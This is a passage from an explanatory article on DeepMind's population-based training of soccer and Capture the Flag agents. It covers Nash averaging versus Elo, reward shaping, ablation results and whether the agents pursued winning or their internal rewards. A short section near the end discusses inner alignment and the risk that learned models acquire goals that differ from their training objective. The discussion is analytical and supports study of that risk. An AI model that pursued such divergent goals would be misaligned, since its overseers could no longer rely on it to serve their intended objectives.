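The evolved rewards may have caused the change, since they made chasing less valuable at about the time agents stopped crowding the ball. But, as in Capture the Flag, growing skill could have changed how the agents played even under fixed rewards. Training a population with fixed weights on the four reward channels, while copying continued and the other settings evolved, would help separate these explanations.

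### Why an Elo rating was not enough

Capture the Flag had scripted bots and human players to compare the agents with. The new soccer game had neither, so Liu and colleagues had to choose opponents from among their own trained teams. The choice of opponents matters when results are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out two weaknesses of Elo ratings. First, Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating, so it predicts an even match between any two, although one always wins. Second, the ratings depend on how many copies of each player take part.

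In a hypothetical population of 32 agents, 20 play scissors, six play rock and six play paper. If a draw counts as half a win, a rock agent scores 73% against the other 31 agents, a scissors agent 50% and a paper agent 27%. Population-based training with Elo ratings would replace paper agents with copies of rock, although paper beats rock every time. Once rock became common, paper would have the advantage, and the population could cycle through the three strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that extra copies can cause problems when Elo guides population-based training.

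Such cycles also occur between real game-playing programs. Balduzzi and colleagues describe one among two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. The first AlphaGo version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings wrongly favoured the second AlphaGo version over the first.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as an alternative. It starts with a table A of results, in which Aᵢⱼ is positive if agent i tends to beat agent j and Aⱼᵢ is the same number with the opposite sign. They use the logarithm of the odds of winning. Two imaginary managers then each choose a mixture of agents, p and q, and the first manager's expected result is

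pᵀAq = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ Aᵢⱼ qⱼ.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures that neither manager can improve on alone. Because the game is symmetric, there is a mixture p* that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each agent's rating is its average result against this mixture:

nᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ p*ⱼ.

If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the method rates every agent by its results against that agent. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice gets a third of the weight.

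Balduzzi and colleagues show what happens when someone adds a copy. In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, which is a log-odds of 4.6. They then add a second copy of C:

| Agent | Simple average | Weight in the Nash mixture | Nash rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | +1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

The simple average makes B look best because B now has two copies of C to beat. Nash averaging divides C's third between the copies, so the ratings do not change. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Nash averaging is a rediscovery and generalization of "maximal lotteries", which also chooses between options by giving each a probability.

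### The evaluators form a cycle

Liu and colleagues applied Nash averaging to ten earlier soccer teams from a variety of training methods, using a million tournament matches. Only three teams received any weight:

| Match | How often the first team won or drew |
|---|---|
| A against B | 59.7% |
| B against C | 71.1% |
| C against A | 65.3% |

These percentages show a cycle only when combined with the Nash weights, because two teams can both avoid defeat in more than half their matches against each other if draws are common. Each of the three teams in the Nash mixture must have an average goal difference of zero against the mixture. No team can beat both of the others or lose to both, because its average would then be above or below zero. Each team must therefore beat one and lose to the other, unless all three are exactly level, which is very unlikely after so many matches.

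The Elo ranking was different, with B first at 1,084, C second at 1,069 and A only fifth at 1,016. By the standard formula, B should have won about 60% of its matches against A (Liu and colleagues give 62%), but it won only 40.3%.

The researchers then used A, B and C as fixed opponents for their new agents. They measured each agent's expected goal difference against the three, weighted by the Nash mixture. Because the first goal ends the match, this difference equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. An agent that won 45% of its matches, drew 30% and lost 25% would score 0.2.

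This score depends on only three opponents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the general objection that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks when much more data is available. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is only as good as the set of agents supplied, and that a small change in the results can change the weights sharply. In one of their examples, a tiny change shifts the weights from an even split between two agents to all on one.

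Other soccer researchers still found Nash averaging useful. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) used it to select opponents for the next stage of training. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) used it as the outer loop's fitness measure for DeepMind's later humanoid players. In the earlier experiments with simple bodies, Elo determined which agents to copy, and Nash averaging was used only to evaluate the results.

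### What each component added

Liu and colleagues added the components of their method one at a time. Agents could first copy one another at two billion steps, and evolution improved the population soon afterward. The agents in this comparison did not have the two shaping rewards, so the gain did not depend on evolving the weight for chasing the ball. It could have come from copying better networks, tuning the learning settings, or both.

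Adding the two shaping rewards made early learning much faster, and agents quickly began to beat an opponent that acted at random. Memory also helped, mainly in the critic. The critic is not told which agents are playing, and the same position is worth more against weak opponents than against strong ones. With memory, it can estimate the other players' strength from how they have played so far.

Agents with memory in both the policy and the critic performed as well as the evaluators after about 22 billion steps, while agents without memory took about 35 billion. Liu and colleagues' sentence lists the two versions in the opposite order, but matching the step counts this way fits their statement that memory helped and their later figures. Memory in the policy seemed to make results against the evaluators slightly worse. The researchers suggest that these policies may have adapted too closely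 to the habits of their own population.

Liu and colleagues also held a tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five populations, each trained for 50 billion steps:

| Version | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Expected win rate against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, no shaping rewards, no memory | 898 | – | – |
| Shaping rewards added | 956 | 58 | 58% |
| Memory added to the critic | 1,006 | 50 | 57% |
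| Separate channels and discount factors added | 1,069 | 63 | 59% |
| Memory added to the policy | 1,071 | 2 | 50% |

The agents in the first row received rewards only for scoring and conceding. Based on their rating, they would still be expected to win 42% of matches against the version with shaping rewards, counting draws as half a win. In Capture the Flag, by contrast, the agent rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. Soccer was an easier test because matches were shorter and ended at the first goal, agents didn't have to process images, and the discount factor could evolve. Still, the soccer result shows that shaping rewards can speed up learning without being essential to it.

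As in the Capture the Flag comparisons, the size of each gain may depend on the order of the additions and on chance.

### Did separate discount factors help?

The version with separate discount factors and memory in both networks learned faster than the equivalent version with one discount factor. It reached a score of 0.2 against the evaluators after 15 billion steps, while the other version took 35 billion. But the version with one discount factor finished with the better score.

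The version with separate discount factors nevertheless had the highest Elo rating in the tournament. Liu and colleagues conclude that their training populations were less diverse than the three evaluators, which came from different training methods. An agent could therefore become very good at beating teams like those it had trained with but do less well against the evaluators.

The tournament does not test this explanation well, because it left out the version with memory in both networks and a single discount factor, which finished ahead against the evaluators. The top rating therefore shows that separate discount factors did well against the four other entrants in the table above, but not that they beat the closest competitor.

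The tournament's best comparison is between the two versions with memory only in the critic, where separate channels and discount factors added 63 points. That gain may not come from the discount factors alone, because the researchers introduced separate value predictions for each channel at the same time. Testing a version with four separate predictions but one shared discount factor would show which change produced the gain.

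## What happened when the soccer players had humanoid bodies?

DeepMind's next soccer players had simulated human bodies, and they too went from crowding around the ball to dividing up the work and passing. They needed much more help than the earlier players, including recordings of human footballers and four practice drills. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, a 2021 preprint that appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2022, also reports that agents given two extra rewards for teamwork played worse than agents without them.

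### A harder body

The earlier soccer player could push itself along, turn and jump. The humanoid has 56 independent joint movements, and its policy chooses a target for each of them every 30 milliseconds, or 1,500 times in a 45-second match. The humanoid also has to keep its balance to avoid falling over.

An untrained agent with a humanoid body cannot stand, so it has little chance of reaching the ball and learns little from a reward for running towards it. Google DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* describes an earlier humanoid, trained by trial and error alone, that started by twitching randomly and quickly fell down.

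The matches were again two against two, but the ball now bounced off the edges of the pitch, and play continued after a goal with everyone in new random positions. A player could therefore score and keep earning shaping rewards for the rest of the match, which it couldn't do in the earlier game.

### Imitation, drills and matches

In the first stage, the researchers used 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings of people playing football. They cut the recordings into 1,245 snippets of four to eight seconds and trained a separate policy to imitate each one. About 100 snippets showed players on the ground, for example slide tackling or getting back up, and the researchers expected these to help the agents recover from falls.

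The researchers then combined the policies into a single motor module. During its training, one network compressed the next moments of a movement into 60 numbers, called a motor intention, and a second network turned the intention and the body's current state into joint targets. The researchers kept only the second network and stopped training it. From then on, an agent's policy chose motor intentions instead of joint targets.

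Even a random motor intention produces a coordinated movement, so an untrained player's early movements look more like stepping and turning than twitching. This benefit does not come from having fewer choices, since the player now has 60 instead of 56.

The second stage consisted of four drills:

| Drill | Task |
|---|---|
| Follow | Stay close to a moving target |
| Dribble | Keep the ball close to a moving target |
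| Shoot | Score with at most three touches |
| Kick to target | Get the ball to a distant target within two to six seconds |

The researchers trained a population of agents on each drill, again with an inner and an outer loop. Fitness depended on performance in the drill, not on match results. For example, in the dribbling drill an agent received e^(−d/2) at each step, where d is the distance from the ball to the target. This is 1 if the ball is on the target and 0.37 if it is two metres away. The inner loop also used shaping rewards, such as one for moving towards the ball, and the outer loop adjusted their weights.

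The best agent from each drill then served as the teacher for a new network, which learned to copy its movements using only information available in a match. The dribbling network, for instance, did not observe the target, so it learned to dribble in no particular direction. The shooting network did not observe the goal, so it learned to kick in general.

In the third stage, the agents played full matches. They could choose any motor intention, but training penalized them for moving too differently from all four drill skills.

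### What the outer loop evolved

In this last stage, the inner loop maximized

J − λ E[ Σₜ D(π ‖ β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄) ].

J is the sum over reward channels from the earlier soccer work. The policy is π, the four drill skills are μ₁ to μ₄, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the mixture of skills. The shares β₁ to β₄ add up to 1, and λ sets the overall strength of the pull towards the drills.

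The mixture lets an agent switch between skills. If it behaves exactly like drill i, its divergence at that step is at most −ln βᵢ, however different the other three skills are. With equal shares of 0.25, this limit is 1.39. If evolution cut the share of shooting to 0.05, its limit would rise to 3.0, so an agent could receive a larger penalty for a movement that only the shooting drill had taught. Four separate penalties would instead push a player towards following and dribbling even while it was shooting.

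Trained agents switched between skills. Over an hour of play, an agent's movements were on average closest to the follow skill, which is mostly running and turning. Around left-footed kicks, its movements became less like that skill and more like the three ball skills.

The outer loop evolved these 13 numbers, along with settings of the learning process such as the learning rate:

| Setting | How many | What it controls |
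|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | 4 | How much each reward channel counts |
| Discount factors | 4 | How far ahead each channel counts |
| Drill shares | 4 | Which skills the agent should resemble |
| Overall pull | 1 | How closely it should resemble them |

The four reward channels were nearly the same as before, but according to the reward table in the appendix, only the team-mate closest to the ball could now earn the reward for moving towards it.

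This change matters for any claim that teamwork emerged by itself. In the earlier game, both team-mates received a reward for chasing the ball. Here, only the closer one does, so a player five metres from the ball loses no chasing reward by going elsewhere when its team-mate is two metres away. The researchers write that their frequent rewards "do not encourage coordination directly". Players receive no reward for passing, but the closest-player condition removes much of the incentive to crowd the ball.

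### Selection among 16 agents

Each population had 16 agents, half as many as in the earlier soccer experiments. For every match, the system drew two agents and formed each team from two copies of one agent. Match results therefore showed how well two copies worked together, which the Capture the Flag ratings could only estimate. But the agents got no practice with unfamiliar teammates, and their cooperation may depend on a partner with identical habits.

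Fitness was an agent's Nash rating within the current population. Older results counted for less, because the agents were still learning.

The outer loop replaced the least fit agent with a copy of another agent chosen at random, so the best agent was no more likely to be copied than the second worst. Good settings spread because they kept an agent from coming last, which is weaker selection than always copying a stronger agent.

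The new copy inherited the other agent's networks, and its settings mixed the two agents' values, with mutations. The preprint does not give the size of the mutations or show how the reward weights changed, so it is unknown whether the reward for chasing the ball faded as it had in the earlier soccer agents. In one match the researchers analysed, however, that reward still made up most of the return a trained agent predicted.

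### From crowding to passing

The researchers trained three independent populations for 80 billion steps each, which took six weeks. After about two weeks, the best agent decisively beat all 13 fixed evaluation opponents. The agent in the researchers' videos was trained in two generations of 40 billion steps each, and training also encouraged the second generation to act like the best agent from the first.

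Basic movement came quickly. After six hours, agents got up from 80% of their falls. During the first day, or about 1.5 billion steps, they became faster and won the ball more often, but both team-mates increasingly crowded around it. Then the trend reversed:

| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Fell during the first day | Above 0.85 |
| Share of touches that were passes of at least 5 m | Low | 6% |
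| Share of passes that travelled at least 10 m | Below 20% after a day | About 40% |
| Influence of the ball's position on the agent, relative to the team-mate's | 40 times | Less than 5 times |
| Probe score | Below 50% | 60% |

The influence figures come from counterfactual policy divergence, the test used on the earlier soccer agents.

Division of labour has an exact definition:

1 − (share of time both team-mates are within 2 m of the ball) / (share of time at least one is).

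A score of 0.85 means that when one player is near the ball, the other is also near it only 15% of the time. The score does not measure whether the second player is doing anything useful, since a team-mate lying on the ground five metres away would raise it as much as one running into space.

Measurements provide some evidence that the agents' positioning was useful. The researchers borrowed a statistic from human football called off-ball scoring opportunity. For each place on the pitch, it multiplies the chance that the ball goes there, the chance that the receiving player controls it and the chance of scoring from there. Its value at the receiver's position rose during training, although the agents received no reward for it. But the researchers fitted the model behind the statistic separately at each stage of training, using the agents' current running speed, passing and scoring record.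 The statistic would therefore also rise if the agents stood in the same places but became better at scoring from a given distance.

The probe score comes from a five-second test. A "passer" starts near the ball deep in its own half, with a team-mate on one wing near the halfway line and two defenders in the middle. The passer gets 1 if its first forward kick sends the ball towards the team-mate's side, 0 if it sends the ball to the other side, and 0.5 if it kicks backwards or a defender reaches the ball first. An agent that ignored its team-mate would average 50%.

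A score of 60% is therefore a modest preference. Kicks to the correct side outnumbered kicks to the wrong side by 20 in every 100 trials, and a kick counted even if the ball did not reach the team-mate. The passing test for the earlier soccer agents was stricter because it counted completed passes. The humanoids' longer passes and better division of labour are stronger evidence of teamwork than their probe score.

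### What happened without drills or frequent rewards

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers trained three populations of 16 agents under each of four conditions and rated them against the same fixed opponents. All four conditions used the motor module, the goal rewards and population-based training.

| Condition | Drill skills | Two movement rewards | Two teamwork rewards | Result |
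|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes | No | Best, with similar ratings in all three populations |
| Goal rewards only | Yes | No | No | Very poor in all three |
| No drills | No | Yes | No | Poor, with large differences between populations |
| Added teamwork rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good, but generally below standard |

Agents rewarded only for goals learned to score, but they moved slowly and could not get up after a fall. The reward for moving towards the ball probably taught the other agents to get up, because a player on the ground earns almost none of it. A fall affects goals much less immediately, and a team-mate may score anyway.

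Agents with simple bodies had still been competitive without movement rewards, but these rewards mattered more once the agents could fall over. Even the humanoids rewarded only for goals had some indirect help, because the drill skills they imitated came from agents trained with such rewards.

Agents without the drill skills learned poor ways of moving and kept using them. In two of the three populations, they crossed the pitch by rolling on the floor. In the third, they learned to run but controlled the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands, which the rules allowed. Rolling is easier to learn than running, and an agent that rolls well may lose reward during its first clumsy attempts to stand. Copying could not solve this if every agent in the population rolled.

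The drills therefore did something that neither the motor module nor evolved reward weights could do alone. Later work on physical robots also builds up soccer from separate skills. *SkillX* (2026) describes a single policy for a real humanoid that learns dribbling, trapping and shooting, with a separate critic and model of natural movement for each skill. DeepMind itself next moved to a simpler game on real hardware. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained small humanoid robots to play one against one.

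The four conditions do not show how much evolving the rewards helped, because the outer loop adjusted the reward weights in all of them. A fifth condition with the standard rewards at fixed weights would have tested this. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a team strategy through fictitious self-play, in which a policy practises against a mixture of earlier policies. Its four-legged robots learned coordinated passing, interception and changing roles. This makes it less likely that such teamwork depends on population-based training, although the robots and the training differed in many other ways.

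### Why did rewarding teamwork make the agents worse?

One of the two added rewards went to an agent for kicking the ball towards its team-mate. The other went to team-mates for spreading out so that they controlled more of the pitch. Good teams do both, and the standard agents had learned to do both without these rewards.

The added rewards had little effect on most of the behaviours the researchers measured. Agents got up, ran and controlled the ball about as well as before. But the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower, so the agents were attacking less directly.

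The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the rewards conflicted. Suppose a player can kick the ball at 10 metres per second, with the goal straight ahead and its team-mate directly to the side. If the rewards for moving the ball towards each of them have equal weights, the immediate rewards are:

| Direction of the kick | Reward for the goal | Reward for the team-mate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
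| Straight at the goal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Halfway between | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Straight at the team-mate | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The highest reward goes to a kick that reaches neither, which shows how two sensible rewards can combine to encourage a bad kick. That kick also moves the ball towards the goal 29% more slowly than a direct shot. This is close to the measured 30% only by coincidence, since the real average covers dribbling, passes and everything else that happens to the ball.

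The other explanation is that population-based training "appear[s] to struggle" with the larger set of numbers to tune, perhaps because 16 agents were too few. Two more reward channels add two weights and two discount factors, which raises the count from 13 to 17, not including the learning settings. The increase is modest, and the method had tuned the first 13 well enough for all three standard populations to do well. But a population that replaces only its weakest member, with a copy of a random one, is poor at separating good settings from bad.

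The two explanations are not really alternatives. The larger set of rewards includes the standard rewards as a special case, with the two teamwork weights at zero. If the teamwork rewards were harmful and the outer loop worked well, it should have reduced their weights until they hardly mattered, and the agents should have ended up about as strong as the standard ones. A conflict can explain why the teamwork rewards did harm, but it doesn't explain why evolution failed to lower their weights enough to prevent it.

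Evolution may also have reduced the weights too late. Agents learned under the original weights until then, and could have kept habits from that period. The critic also had to predict six returns instead of four, which may have slowed learning even if the extra weights were small.

The evolved weights would help decide between these possibilities. If the teamwork weights stayed high, the outer loop failed to remove them. If they fell near zero and the agents still played worse, the damage came from early training or from the extra work for the critic. Training the same six rewards with 32 or 64 agents would test whether the population was too small.

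The evaluation method could also explain some of the difference. The outer loop selected agents for beating others in their own population, while the ratings came from matches against the 13 fixed opponents. The earlier soccer work had found that the two measures could rank methods differently. The researchers do not report direct matches between the standard agents and those with teamwork rewards.

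Agents that passed more often and over longer distances had higher ratings, but this does not mean that rewarding passes should make a team stronger. The comparison combined all four conditions, so it included agents that rolled along the floor, which were bad at passing and everything else. Even among good players, passing may result from skill, because an agent has to keep its balance and control the ball before it has time to pass to a team-mate.

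The researchers suggest that future work teach cooperation in the same way as the drill skills. A reward for kicking towards a team-mate applies whenever an agent kicks, even when it has an open goal. If cooperation were instead one of several skills in the mixture, an agent could pass in one situation and shoot in the next without a large penalty for either.

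## Were the agents pursuing victory or their internal rewards?

DeepMind's outer loop selected agents for winning, and its inner loop trained them to collect internal reward. This training process alone doesn't show what a trained agent was pursuing. In ordinary matches, winning and collecting internal reward mostly require the same play, and no published experiment on these agents separates the two clearly enough to show which guided them, or whether they had an aim at all.

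### Fitness, reward and policy

The question involves three different things:

| | What it is | When it has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | A score based on match results | When the outer loop chooses which agents to copy |
| Internal reward | A weighted sum of game events or movements | When the inner loop adjusts an agent's network |
| Policy | The network that chooses the actions | At every step of a match |

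A policy can be said to pursue an outcome if it finds another way to reach that outcome when the usual way stops working. In the indoor mazes, for example, the red team's base is red and the blue team's is blue. An agent that had learned to run towards its own colour while holding a flag would capture plenty of flags in normal matches but fail if someone repainted the rooms, whereas an agent that pursued captures would look for its base in some other way.

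DeepMind's researchers wanted fitness, internal reward and the learned policy all to favor winning. Jaderberg and colleagues named their agent "For The Win" because learning from its internal reward was supposed to produce a policy that wins. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* calls the internal reward a "surrogate objective" that is easier to learn from than the match result. According to Liu and colleagues, the soccer agents' rewards came to "align more with the team objective" as they evolved. This claim concerns how well the rewards matched fitness and doesn't establish what the policy learned from them.

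### Why a useful reward can differ from fitness

A learner with limited abilities can achieve more fitness by learning from a reward that differs from fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a formal statement. Let R be the set of rewards an agent could learn from, and let F(h) be the fitness of its whole life history h. The optimal reward is

r* = the r in R that maximizes E[F(h)],

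where h depends on r because the reward shapes what the agent learns to do. The set R includes a reward that pays out exactly when fitness rises. The optimal reward therefore cannot do worse than this fitness-based reward, and it does better whenever some other reward helps the agent learn.

The definition does not tell us how large the advantage is, so Singh and colleagues measured it in a simulation. An agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward tables, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

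| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the top row mattered most. That row penalizes thirst by an extra 0.04, although thirst is not part of the fitness measure. Every table that beat the best fitness-based reward also penalized thirst. But the penalty had to be about the right size, because some tables made agents drink so often that they neglected to eat.

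The penalty for conceding a capture works much like the penalty for thirst. It gives the agent feedback during the match about something that will matter later.

The gap can be very large, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues found in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). In one of their experiments, a simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could see a worm only when it was on the same square, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned its moves with a model of the world that it learned from experience, but the model could not represent where it had already looked. These are the average results over lives of 10,000 steps:

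| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly for actions it had not taken recently, with some for eating | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. The best reward kept the bird exploring, with a weight of 0.989 on actions it had not taken recently and 0.147 on eating. A potential-based bonus could not have achieved this, because such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy according to the bird's own model was a bad one.

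Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with enough time, an unchanging environment and enough information about its situation could learn from a simple fitness-based reward. The Capture the Flag agents, however, had a limited view, a discount factor that made a distant win almost worthless, and opponents that kept changing. This explains why the researchers could get more wins by rewarding something other than winning. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), a different group from the soccer researchers, extended this work from single agents to teams.

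In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, every agent began untrained, so fitness could affect an agent's behaviour only through the reward it learned from. In DeepMind's method, by contrast, an agent that copied another's internal rewards also copied its policy, so selection could favour a way of playing that no agent had learned from a reward.

For example, if waiting for a team-mate before entering the opposing base wins matches, the habit could spread even though the table lists no reward for it. If the habit reduced the agents' internal reward, further training would tend to remove it, but otherwise it could last. The final policies may therefore have been shaped directly by winning as well as by the internal rewards.

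### Eight tags and a lost match

A small change in reward can make a winning style of play earn more than a losing one. Under Quake's points, ignoring discounting, a player who eight times tags an opponent not carrying the flag and concedes one capture earns 8 points but loses the match 0–1. A player who picks up the flag and captures it earns 7 points and wins 1–0.

If conceding a capture also carries a penalty of c, the losing player's total becomes 8 − c, which is below 7 when c is greater than 1. If the two styles of play are the only choices, an agent with a penalty of 0.9 will learn to tag and lose, while a mutated copy with a penalty of 1.08, which is 20% higher, will learn to capture and win. Selection on match results would then favour the higher penalty, even though the outer loop has no information about why it helps.

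*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on nested learning processes, treats evolution in this sense as a ground truth for faster learning processes. The inner loop can optimize for the wrong things as long as the outer loop keeps checking the results.

But the corrected reward is still not the same as victory. The table below adds two more matches and two larger penalties:

| What the player does | Result | c = 0 | c = 1.08 | c = 2 | c = 10 |
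|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags eight, concedes one capture | 0–1 loss | 8 | 6.92 | 6 | −2 |
| Picks up and captures one flag | 1–0 win | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tags twelve, concedes one capture | 0–1 loss | 12 | 10.92 | 10 | 2 |
| Picks up and captures three flags, concedes two captures | 3–2 win | 21 | 18.84 | 17 | 1 |

With a penalty of 2, losing after twelve tags still earns more reward than a 1–0 win. A penalty of 10 corrects that, but the 3–2 win then earns less than the loss with twelve tags. A penalty between 5 and 7 would put both wins above both losses, but in other matches a loss could still earn more than a win.

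No table of fixed rewards for events can match victory exactly. The fifth capture in a match earns the same reward as the first, although a team that leads 4–0 with ten seconds left gains nothing by scoring again. Selection also tests the rewards only in matches the population actually plays, so if no agent ever tags twelve opponents in a defeat, selection will not eliminate a table that overvalues doing so.

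Once the penalty is high enough to make the agent capture flags, an observer can no longer tell from its play which table it has. The agent would make the same choice between the first two matches whether the penalty was 2 or 10, and so would an agent that cared only about winning.

### What the agents' predicted rewards show

The researchers could examine the soccer agents more closely because these agents' critics predicted the future reward from each channel separately, showing which rewards made up the total at any moment of a match.

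In the simpler soccer game, the two shaping rewards dominated the predictions early in a match. Once one team had a clear advantage, scoring and conceding dominated for all the players. Liu and colleagues infer that evolution had produced a balance in which agents prefer positions with a good chance of scoring. If so, the weights did not have the obvious fault of making endlessly chasing the ball worth more than a goal.

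The humanoid players' predictions followed a different pattern. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* traces one passage of play in which a player kicks the ball twice and scores:

| Moment | Main features of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Overall | The reward for moving towards the ball dominates |
| First kick, deep in the player's own half | Moving the ball towards the goal also contributes significantly |
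| Second kick, a shot | Scoring also becomes significant |
| After the accurate shot | Scoring rises further, then drops when the goal is scored |

The predictions do not support the conclusion that the humanoid aimed mostly to chase the ball and aimed to score only when it was close to goal.

An agent isn't necessarily trying to get a reward just because it predicts a large one. When a team in the simpler game is about to concede, the penalty for conceding presumably dominates its predictions, and the team has every reason to avoid that penalty. The rules also explain part of the shift, since a goal in the simpler game ended the match and left no time to earn more from chasing.

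More importantly, the size of a channel does not tell us how much it affects a decision. If Qⱼ(a) is the critic's prediction for channel j after action a, and αⱼ is the channel's weight, the advantage of action a over action b is

Σⱼ αⱼ [Qⱼ(a) − Qⱼ(b)].

Anything that is the same for both actions cancels out. Here is an invented example for a player near the goal, with the weights already included:

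| Channel | Shoot | Keep dribbling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving towards the ball | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Moving the ball towards the goal | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Scoring | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Conceding | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 54 | 4 |

Chasing the ball makes up 86% of the total for shooting but doesn't affect the choice. Three quarters of the difference between the options comes from scoring, which is only 9% of the total. With other numbers, chasing could determine the choice, so we can't tell from the published totals which of the two does.

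"From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football" also includes a comparison more relevant to this question. It used a five-second passing test to check whether the critics predicted a higher reward for scoring when the ball travelled towards the team-mate's side of the pitch. For both the passer and the receiver, the correlation was negative for about the first ten hours of training and reached 0.2 to 0.4 by the end. The critics had therefore learned, to a modest degree, that a pass makes a goal more likely.

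Even this is evidence about the critic, which helps train the policy but does not choose actions during a match. A critic trained on the matches of a scripted player, which follows fixed rules and does not use rewards, would learn to predict that player's chasing and scoring rewards just as well. Its predictions would describe what tends to follow from the player's behaviour, so they would not show whether the player had a goal.

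The Capture the Flag agents made a single prediction for all 13 events together, so it cannot be split in this way. Jaderberg and colleagues did find that the prediction was sensitive to seeing the flag, other players and the information on the screen, all of which an agent would need to notice whether it was pursuing flags, tags or wins.

### Is the reward the agent's goal?

Some researchers use "reward" and "goal" interchangeably. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, describe rewards as "internal agent goals" and contrast them with the designer's goals. In that vocabulary, the agents pursued their internal rewards, and victory was DeepMind's goal. This usage is convenient for describing the two loops, but it answers the question only by defining an agent's goals as its rewards.

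Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, often distinguish a trained model's goal from the objective used to train it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger defines outer alignment as making the training objective match what people want, and inner alignment as making the model's own objective match the training objective. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that future systems could learn internal goals that carry over to situations unlike their training.

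*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) is about learned models in general. It also discusses when a learned model will be an optimizer in the first place. A game-playing network might have no objective, only a large collection of responses that worked in training.

Over billions of steps, training pushed the agents towards whatever earned internal reward, so "they collect their internal reward" probably describes their behaviour well in familiar matches. That description can fail in unfamiliar matches, because the policy may respond to something that usually accompanied the reward, such as the colour of a room. The policy may also miss available rewards. For example, neither soccer paper reports trained agents running back and forth to exploit the reward for approaching the ball.

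The soccer policies did not receive their rewards as an input, so changing a trained agent's reward weights without further training would not change how it played. The Capture the Flag network did receive its previous reward at every step, so it could in principle have adjusted its play in response, but it is unknown whether it did.

Examining the agents' networks has not settled the question. In both Capture the Flag and humanoid soccer, researchers could predict some future events from a network's internal activity, and in humanoid soccer, better predictions correlated with higher Elo ratings. But an agent would need some information about the future whether it pursued a goal or had simply learned good habits, such as running to where the ball will be.

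### Tests that would separate the explanations

Fetch is the existing experiment that comes closest to answering this question. A pair of agents played without opponents, so they needed only one capture to finish ahead, yet the FTW agents collected 37 flags per match. This looks more like pursuing flags than pursuing victory, but the agents had trained only in matches where opponents could come back from behind, so they had no reason to treat one capture as enough.

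A better test would include a rewarded event that no longer helps the agent win. Researchers could add harmless opponents who wander far from both flags and never touch them. Tagging these opponents would still earn the usual reward but would waste time. An agent that pursued victory should learn to leave them alone, if it could tell they were harmless. An agent that tagged them anyway might be pursuing the reward, or it might tag any opponent it sees.

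Researchers could separate those two possibilities by giving the capture reward for taking the flag to a different place from the one where it scores. In the first test below, bringing the flag home still scores, but the agent gets the capture reward for taking it to the centre of the map. The second test swaps the two locations.

| What guides the agent | Test 1: home scores, centre is rewarded | Test 2: centre scores, home is rewarded |
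|---|---|---|
| Victory | Goes home | Goes to the centre |
| Internal reward | Goes to the centre | Goes home |
| Habit | Goes home | Goes home |

Each explanation predicts a different pair of results. But the agents would have to discover the new rules during a match, and DeepMind's agents had little practice at that. The Capture the Flag paper lists a player's team, shield and flag status as visible on the screen but does not mention the score. A fair test would need agents trained with a visible score and with scoring places that sometimes moved. Otherwise, an agent might go home in both tests only because it could not tell that anything had changed.

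Researchers could also add the harmless players during training to see how much selection contributes. With the outer loop off and the reward for tagging fixed, agents should learn to tag the harmless players whenever that earns more internal reward than the alternatives. With the outer loop on, agents that wasted less time on them should win more often and be copied more, and the reward for tagging might then fall. If that reward stayed high and the agents still ignored easy tags that would have raised their internal reward, selection would probably have changed their play directly, by copying the policies of winning agents.

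## How reliable is population-based training as a way to find rewards?

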